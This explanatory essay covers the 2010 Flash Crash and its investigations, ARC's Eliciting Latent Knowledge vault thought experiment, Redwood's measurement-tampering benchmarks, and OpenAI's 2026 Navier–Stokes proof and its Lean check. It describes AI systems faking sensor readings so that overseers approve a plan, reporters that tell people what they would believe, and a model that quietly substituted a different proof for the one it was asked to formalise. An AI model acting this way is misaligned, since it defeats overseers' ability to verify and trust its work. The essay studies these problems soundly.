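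The researchers expected firms that trade between other buyers and sellers to be willing to take only limited risk, and the records confirmed this. Together, these firms never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. The slower firms normally bought when the price fell and sold when it rose, but this pattern changed during the crash. The high-frequency traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they kept trading the same way during the crash.

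An investigator looking for a malfunctioning high-frequency program would therefore have found no sign of one in this pattern. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else. They left that conclusion out of the published paper's abstract and reported there only that the traders' behaviour didn't change.

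### Sarao and the rival explanations

After the joint report came out, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* concluded from it that "there was no market manipulation". In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a UK-based futures trader, for manipulating the price of E-minis. It accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the complaint, he had adapted an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once and keep moving them so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. He allegedly ran it for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of orders putting downward pressure on the price.

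In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016), and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The CFTC said he had admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on several days, including 6 May 2010. This confirms that he was breaking the law during the crash, but it doesn't settle whether the crash would have happened without him.

Aldrich and colleagues think Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They examined orders at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini market on 34 trading days, and found that imbalances far from the current price, where he placed his orders, had little or no effect on how prices then moved. They think the regulators' original explanation, a badly handled sale in a nervous market, is sufficient. But they concede that nobody can now rule out the possibility that some trading programs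 were monitoring such imbalances, because researchers don't have the programs' specifications.

The fund's role is in dispute too. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders for immediate execution, which would make it a more passive seller than the regulators described. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data, found that half of its orders were for immediate execution. In *The Flash Crash* (a third paper with that main title), they propose that the trading that links markets broke down. Traders normally keep prices aligned by buying where something is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. A summary in INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks affected first also crashed first. The researchers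 call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, since traders might also have withdrawn because they saw trouble coming.

The argument is hard to settle partly because the suspected triggers were usually harmless. The CFTC accused Sarao of using his program on more than 400 trading days. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar sales a year without any trouble. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao, or without the fund. A regulator who had inspected the fund's program in April 2010 would have seen a good track record and no obvious reason to object.

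### Simple rules with unpredictable results

Aldrich and colleagues also built a small artificial market to see how little it takes to produce a crash. One kind of trader buys and sells at random. Two fast traders follow a rule that takes only a few lines of code. If the price has fallen by at least two of the smallest possible steps over the last two moments, they sell to the best remaining buyers and offer to trade again at a lower price. If it has risen by that much, they do the reverse. The researchers ran the market 100 times for each setting, simulating about 17 minutes each time, and counted any move of more than 5 per cent within a minute as a crash.

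When the random trader acted in 80 per cent of moments, no run crashed. At 60 per cent, 45 of the 100 runs did, and at 10 per cent, 80 did. The researchers then imitated the fund by tilting the random trader towards selling by about 9 per cent. This raised the share of runs that crashed from 45 to 54 per cent in the middle case, and from 0 to 2 per cent in the safest one.

The researchers chose these rules because they could produce a crash, and they say the rules do not accurately describe real high-frequency trading. The model therefore shows that programs this simple are enough to cause a crash, but not that such programs were running in 2010. It also illustrates what Humphreys meant by opacity. Anyone can read the rules in a few minutes, but they would have to run the model to learn that the market is safe at 80 per cent and dangerous at 60. Real regulators face a harder problem, because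 they would also have to collect the rules from hundreds of competing firms that have good reason to keep them secret.

### Stopping the fall without understanding it

The Chicago exchange designed its safeguard, Stop Logic, to interrupt chain reactions of sell orders. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, trading pauses. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders can place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

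During the five-second pause, nobody worked out what was wrong. The exchange could stop trading without knowing, because it had set the limit in advance and the limit depended only on the price. The pause gave buyers time to come back, but it didn't end the selling. If the firm that sold until 2:51 was the fund, as the timing suggests, its program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, while prices recovered.

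The pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that some venues had been reporting trades in a popular S&P 500 fund late, without marking them as late. From 2:42:45 the market's shared price feed alternated between current and old prices, which may have led cautious trading programs to withdraw. Share prices kept falling after E-mini trading resumed and turned upwards only about 15 seconds later, when the stream of old prices also paused. The Chicago pause may have helped only by giving the venues a chance to stop reporting late. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the late reports could equally have been a symptom of the frantic trading.

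Even if the pause alone stopped the crash, conditions were unusually favourable. The companies in the index were worth about as much at 2:46 as at 2:32, so investors with a rough idea of the right price could step in and buy. Exchanges could cancel many of the trades made at absurd prices afterwards. Five seconds without trading did little harm, whereas a hospital that switched off its bed-assignment program would still have patients arriving. The pause also applied to every E-mini trader at once, so no trader could gain on a rival by continuing, as a country might in Christiano's scenario.

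The Accenture trades show what happens when a halt covers only part of a system. In June 2010 the SEC and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, began a trial of automatic halts for individual stocks, followed in September by a trial of new procedures for cancelling trades. Price limits are a related remedy that blocks trades outside a band around recent prices. Either a halt or a limit would have prevented a sale of Accenture at one cent, if it had acted fast enough. But both respond to price movements regardless of the cause, so they will also interrupt a fall that reflects real bad news. The new rules did not end flash crashes. INSEAD Knowledge lists one in 2019 and another in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.

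### A record of every order

To make the next reconstruction faster, the SEC adopted a rule in 2012 for a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in US exchange-listed shares and share options, according to Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. This addresses the problem Schapiro described, but the database doesn't include futures. Investigators of a crash like the one in 2010 would still have to combine it with separate records from the futures market, where the trouble seems to have started.

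The database has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but by 2025 the annual cost had passed $248 million, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of dividing the costs, though Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the system in place. Cost cuts have since reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

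In April 2026 the SEC (2026) opened a comprehensive review of the database's cost, purpose, scope, security and privacy. As Katten points out, one question in the review is whether to replace it with a different database. In August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency would rescind the 2012 rule and consider whether it had the resources to take over the system (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). According to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, no changes are expected before late 2027. The objections to the database's expense and to the amount of private information it holds are fair, but its benefit is easy to underrate between crashes, when few people need to reconstruct what happened.

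Even a perfect record of orders would leave out the reasons for them. It would show that a program stopped buying at 2:44, but not whether the program was reacting to the price, a delayed data feed or a limit on its owner's losses. In 2010 the owner could probably have found the reason by reading the program's rules. If the program had learned its strategy from past data, as AI trading systems can, even the owner might not have known why it stopped.

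Regulators could prepare for this by requiring firms to keep an exact copy of each trading program as it ran each day. Investigators could then feed it the recorded prices, remove the delayed ones and see whether it still stopped buying at 2:44. This test would work even if nobody could read the program, but it would explain only one firm's behaviour. To find out whether the market would have crashed anyway, investigators would have to run the other firms' programs together with it.

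## The SmartVault thought experiment: judging a plan by its predicted result

In May 2010 prices fell so far that everyone could see something was wrong. Overseers have a harder job when the measurements look perfect because the plan has interfered with them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a thought experiment about a diamond to study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation. They wanted a way to train an AI model to report its "latent knowledge", which is information that it uses to make predictions but doesn't report.

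### How a stolen diamond gets full marks

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but she doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so she has an AI system operate it. The system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the camera would show after each one. It carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Nobody could watch the footage for every sequence, so a model trained on people's ratings does most of the rating.

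Some sequences of actions are easy to follow, such as shutting a door in front of a thief. Others are far too complicated, but people can still rate them by the picture they lead to, because anyone can recognise a diamond on a pedestal. Keeping the thief out, swapping the diamond for a glass copy and making the camera replay old footage all lead to the same picture, so all three get full marks.

The search may even favour a plan that fakes the footage over one that protects the diamond. Suppose the best honest plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal 95 per cent of the time, while replaying old footage produces a picture of the diamond 99 per cent of the time. A system that chooses the plan with the best predicted picture will replay the old footage, even if it has no desire to deceive the owner.

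Christiano and colleagues think the owner should install more cameras, but relying on the cameras would put her in the same arms race as the people in Christiano's story about the automated economy. She could also refuse any plan that nobody can understand, but if such plans work very well, somebody else will probably use them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the model what happened instead. To predict that the camera will still show the diamond after a thief has taken it, the model must somehow have used the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. If the owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

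### The predictor and the reporter

The authors describe one way to build the model that predicts the footage, which they call the predictor. Call the footage so far *before*, the proposed sequence *action* and the later footage *after*. The predictor's internal state, *z*, is a list of numbers that represents what it has inferred about the situation. It has three parts:

1. The first part takes *before* and *action* and produces a range of likely values for *z*.
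2. The second part does the same with *after* as well, so it has the benefit of hindsight. Developers need it for training.
3. The third part takes *z* and gives a probability for each possible version of *after*.

Training adjusts all three parts to reduce a single number, the loss:

loss = (gap between the first two parts' estimates of *z*) − log p(*after* | *z*)

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The other term penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the camera then showed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The diamond doesn't appear in the formula, so training makes the predictor keep track of it only as far as that helps predict footage.

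The reporter is an additional model that takes *z* and a question in ordinary language and produces an answer. To train it, a person looks at *before*, *action* and *after*, asks a question that she thinks has a clear answer, and scores what the reporter says:

reporter's loss = penalty(*before*, *action*, *after*, question, answer)

A good answer gets no penalty. The developers use only cases in which people are confident about what happened. For instance, they might let a weak AI system run the vault, because its attempts to tamper with the camera would be obvious. They hope a reporter that answers these questions correctly will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened. But the penalty depends on what a person concluded from the footage and the actions, so what really happened in the room affects it only if the person could work it out.

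### Two reporters with identical scores

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. People's net has variables such as "where the diamond is", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models are messier, but they think a good training method should at least work in this simple case.

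One possible reporter is the *direct translator*. It finds the diamond among the predictor's variables, works out whether people would call that place "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", and answers accordingly. Another is the *human simulator*, which works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would believe, and answers with that. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

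| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door shuts and the thief leaves with nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A hand, then a photograph | No | No | Yes |
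| The camera replays old footage while the thief takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training can use only the first three cases, in which both reporters have a loss of zero. A million more examples that people can label would leave them tied. If a labeller ever makes a confident mistake, the human simulator will have a lower loss, because it repeats the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for the correct answer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open which of the two training would produce, but raises the concern that nothing in the loss favours the direct translator, the honest reporter.

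### Two proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treated the search for a better method as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible case in which the training would produce a dishonest reporter. One such case is enough to defeat the proposal. They chose this demanding standard because they feared a method might work on AI systems as capable as people but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another.

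One proposal is to let a person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so she labels the example herself. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

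The breaker replies that the reporter could imitate a better observer, who checks all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would catch any trick that a human operator could devise and would again tie with the direct translator. It would still fail in the case where the owner needs it most, when the AI system exploits something that people have no concept of, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

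The builder could respond by having AI assistants teach the operator more science. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate would make these assistants honest. Even so, explaining what the predictor has learned might take much more computation than learning it did. For example, the paper suggests that a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could take much less computation to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The paper presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that explaining usually takes more computation than learning. If it does, teaching alone won't let people keep up with what the predictor learns.

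The builder's other approach is to keep the examples unchanged and add a penalty for the reporter's complexity to the loss. This should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the translator only has to encode how the predictor represents a few human concepts.

This penalty works only while the predictor is fairly small. Suppose the human simulator has a fixed size *H*, and the honest reporter's size is *c* × *N*, where *N* is the number of variables in the predictor. The penalty favours the honest reporter as long as *N* is less than *H*/*c*, but developers can keep building larger predictors while the human simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, even the rule for counting the people in it could be very long.

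Penalising the time a reporter takes is more promising. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the human simulator has to work out again what a person would conclude. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample, but it works only if this extra work is fairly easy, and the paper left open whether some clever set of training questions could make it hard enough. None of the paper's proposals survived every case it considered, but it didn't show that the problem is impossible. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists, even by this standard, at perhaps 50 per cent.

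### Tests on code, stories and small models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. In one round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator's answers depend only on what a person would see. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the footage, so its answers would vary without becoming more truthful.

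Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the vault into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated thousands of short computer programs in which the vault is a list that starts with a "Diamond" in it. Some lines of code act as a protector and others as a robber. Three measurements check the shine of whatever is in the list, its hardness, and whether its printed description includes "Diamond". In a fake success, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description.

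The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the code. They then tried to tell from the model's internal activity whether the diamond was really there, without using the true answers. They had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent were fakes. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

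Several methods used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. One of them used examples of tampering that fooled only some of the measurements. If the shine suggests a diamond and the hardness doesn't, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such disagreements, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. This requires some tampering attempts to fail visibly, because the probe needs examples to learn from.

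On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. They fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers according to its discussion, but came close according to its summary table. Another dataset contained stories about AI systems with a profit target, some of which deceive the auditor. The tampering probe was the best method on this dataset but was far from perfect. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the model's internal activity contained the information. On a third dataset, where the task was to judge whether a program that passed its tests was correct, the simple baselines beat the new methods.

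Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering code themselves or had another AI model write the deceptive stories. The model they probed had no reason to hide anything. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a probe would keep working if developers used it to train a powerful system, which might then learn plans that the probe misses.

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces another project on the problem, notes that researchers most often try to find out what a model has learned by asking it in some way. Asking doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because a chatbot trained on answers that people rated highly could have learned to say either what is true or what its raters would believe.

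### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to get around the problem by looking at *why* a model predicts a diamond on camera. Normally, it does so because the diamond will be there. If it predicts the same picture for a different reason, such as a hacked camera, an alarm could go off. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how the method would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but work on the idea is mostly on hold.

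The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been trying to understand why models behave as they do. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a narrower goal of predicting a neural network's behaviour better than one could by running it on random inputs. Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails once in a million cases, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching one. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's internal numbers, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones.

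The results so far are modest. *Low probability estimation* describes experiments on language models with one to four layers, in which methods that examined a model's internals did better than simple random sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the model. The Alignment Research Center has since beaten random sampling by a wide margin on untrained networks, whose settings are random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it says it is a long way from using such estimates to train the most advanced models.

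Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan will work only if explaining a complex behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He and his colleagues illustrated the same doubt with AlphaFold five years earlier. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

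### Is it easier to check a plan than to invent one?

How much the owner needs an honest reporter depends on how often people can check a plan for themselves. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, argued that people couldn't safely check any plan powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. He reasoned that an AI system able to devise such a plan would understand the subject better than its overseers, so they couldn't foresee everything the plan would do. Christiano replied the same year that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, research and engineering show that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field.

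John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. People often cite NP as evidence, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that this proves little because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample from outside NP, he notes that it is easy to write a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

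This is correct, but an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can reject any she can't check and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth's everyday example is more troubling for Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he argues that buyers often miss a product's faults because they don't know what to pay attention to, and mentions a dispute with Christiano over single-hose portable air conditioners. These machines blow air from the room outdoors, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere in the house. A buyer who holds her hand in front of the machine will feel cold air and may never think about the gaps. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to miss faults for the same reason.

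Factoring large numbers is a task where Christiano is clearly right. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can check an answer in a split second. Even by long multiplication, the check takes only about a million single-digit multiplications. It works even if the answer comes from an enemy, because the only other pair of whole numbers that gives the same product is 1 and the product itself.

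Now suppose the vault's owner has to check that a sequence of 10,000 actions will keep her diamond safe. She knows what she wants as clearly as the person with the prime numbers does, but she can't test for it directly because she has only predicted footage. Even if the footage shows the diamond in place, a single convincing fake would be enough to fool her, so she would have to rule out every way of faking it, including ways she has never thought of. If she is wrong, she may lose the diamond without finding out, whereas someone with the wrong factors can ask again.

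Inventing a good plan for the vault may still be harder than checking one, as Christiano would expect. But the owner can't tell from this comparison whether she can do the checking. If people would need 10,000 years to invent the plan and 100 years to check it, checking would be a hundred times easier, yet she still couldn't finish it tonight.

She could allow only plans that her engineers can understand, such as thicker walls and simpler locks. Whether this is good enough depends on how much protection she gives up. Yudkowsky claims that, for the most important tasks, no plan simple enough to check would work. His general argument about the gap between people and a smarter system seems too weak to rule out every such plan. Christiano's appeal to research and engineering also has a weakness, because the inventors in his examples were people, and their reviewers could usually understand a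 flaw once somebody explained it.

Christiano now emphasises this limit. In *returning to arc*, he writes that even optimists about monitoring AI systems typically expect it to fail at some point, when people who can't trust their AI advisers can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. He says nobody knows when that will happen. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

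The vault's owner could look for this point in advance by asking an engineer she trusts to hide a trick in one of the plans, then showing her inspectors exactly where it is. If they still couldn't see why the diamond would disappear, she should stop approving plans of that complexity based on their footage. If they did understand, she would know only that they can recognise a trick that a person could invent.

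## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof: verified before it was understood

The vault's owner had only predicted footage to judge by. A mathematician with a proof is much better off, because a computer can check every step once somebody has written it in a suitable language. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a computer-checked version of it. Mathematicians soon agreed that the result was correct, but those who read the paper learned very little from it.

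### What OpenAI announced

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid modeled as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules.

For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether this description can break down. A fluid might start out moving smoothly, yet its speed might grow without limit within a finite time, such as ten seconds. Mathematicians call this a blow-up or a singularity. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey slow to pour, works against a blow-up by smoothing out the motion.

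In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official wording contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps moving smoothly. Statements C and D say that a blow-up can happen, and they allow a smooth outside force.

On 8 September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the energy stays finite while the speed grows without limit. The hard part was making the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion, since an infinite force would easily break the equations. The terms for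 acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

OpenAI had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two of the Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 agents, which were copies of the model working in parallel and messaging one another, found the Navier–Stokes proof. A smaller group had already settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents as a starting point. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents began.

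By then they had produced around 130 billion output tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model writes. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all. The resulting paper is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

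Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). OpenAI denies having had access to their work but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

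### Why mathematicians believe a paper they can't read

"The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR. He uses AI in his own research and thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. But the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Buckmaster, who has a quarrel with OpenAI, called it terribly written.

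Few of them think the proof is wrong, because OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Rewriting mathematics in such a language is called formalisation. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, had spent another 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version.

To see how Lean checks a proof, take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A Lean proof could have four steps:

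1. The polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean multiplies out the brackets and confirms that the two sides agree.
2. (x − 1)² is at least zero. Lean's library of proven results includes the fact that the square of a real number is never negative.
3. x + 1 is at least zero. This follows from the assumption that x is at least −1.
4. The product is at least zero, by another result in the library.

A small core program checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If one step doesn't follow, the code fails to compile and there is no proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean reports it. Anyone can download OpenAI's code and run the check again without trusting OpenAI, its model or the mathematicians who like the result. Hardwig's chain of trust had to end with a person who had the evidence, but here it can end with a program that applies the same rules whoever wrote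 the proof, and a person who has read the theorem's statement.

That last person is easy to forget. "Lean has verified the proof" sounds like one claim, but someone relying on it usually wants the answers to three questions:

| Question | How to answer it | Result for OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the problem? | Someone reads the statement and all the definitions behind it | Probably yes |
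| Is the formal proof valid? | Lean checks every step | Yes, the code compiles |
| Does the formal proof match the written paper? | Someone compares the two, passage by passage | No, in at least two places |

### Proving the right statement

Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily a theorem can differ from what was intended. A textbook might define n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from zero upwards. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The textbook might then define r as 1/(n + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

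A faithful translator would have to stop and point out that r doesn't exist. But Lean's library, by convention, gives 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the equation compiles without an error that would reveal the textbook's mistake.

Mistakes about meaning can spread through a large project. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users Bastounis and colleagues quote, could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had tried to prevent such errors, mainly by having other AI systems check the translations. People caught the errors quickly, but they may struggle to do so as formal proofs get longer.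 Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long.

The check is easier for Navier–Stokes because experts agreed on the wording decades ago. Anders Hansen, one of the critics, thinks OpenAI's code does represent a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Even so, the official wording may not capture everything people wanted to know. Scientific American calls the outside force an often-overlooked piece of the equations. Statements A and C can both be true, since A covers only fluids with no outside force. OpenAI's result therefore solves the problem as the institute posed it, but leaves open whether a viscous fluid can blow up with no outside force. A mathematician can see this by reading the four statements, but Lean's check of the proof would not reveal it.

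### A wrong proof that became a right one

The mismatch between the code and the paper is harder to spot. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate it with a bad proof of the claim about x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof uses the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the premise that both factors are at least zero whenever x is at least −1.

The author has squared the wrong bracket, and setting x to 0 exposes both errors. The polynomial equals 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1 × 1 = −1. The factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1, so the second statement is also false.

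They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof, with the correct factorisation. The theorem is true, so Lean accepted it. A student who checked her homework this way would see that the code compiled and hand in her wrong answer.

The model did what this kind of task rewards. An AI system that formalises a proof typically writes code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. No step in this process compares the code with the original argument. If the original is wrong, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

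### Four derivatives or five

The same thing seems to have happened in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result in the paper, concerns a function F on a flat surface that repeats in two directions. Undoing a differentiation of F along one fixed line can magnify small ripples, so the lemma limits how rough the result can be. In the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of the result takes m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean code that Bastounis and colleagues found is weaker because it requires m + 5.

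The two arguments sum different infinite series. F is a sum of waves, and in a function with m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, a wave of frequency k has amplitude at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies that bound by kᵐ, and undoing the differentiation can multiply it by another k, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums a series whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴.

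By this count four derivatives are enough, so the mismatch doesn't suggest that the paper's lemma is false. It matters because Lean checked only the lemma in the code, which differs from the one in the paper. Further on, Bastounis and colleagues found that the code has a different bound on the effect of pressure and reaches it in a different way. They asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, and it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look and what they suspected, and they still had to compare the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

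They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI's response, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and it doesn't matter for the theorem, since one valid proof is enough. But it is awkward for anyone trying to learn from the result, because the computer-checked proof is in code that hardly anyone will read, and no computer has checked the argument that people can read.

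### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much bigger claim that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. That problem, Wentworth's example of an impossible task, is to tell whether any given program will stop.

Their argument builds on the textbook with the number that doesn't exist. To translate the passage faithfully, a translator has to know whether n exists. This is easy with x + y = n. For more complicated equations with nine or more unknowns, they show that no program can always determine whether n exists, even with help from a machine that solves the halting problem. They then strengthen the result and state informally that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

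The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text perfectly, but as with Wentworth's example, nobody needs one. Someone reading one paper can ask its author to prove that n exists, and refuse to go on until he does. The study's practical evidence, from the two Navier–Stokes passages and Meta's textbooks, is a better reason to worry than the theorem. It also suggests a remedy. An AI company could have people compare the main lemmas with the code before it releases either.

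### The four colour theorem and proofs nobody can survey

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years earlier. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours. This meant that no such map exists, but nobody could check all the cases by hand.

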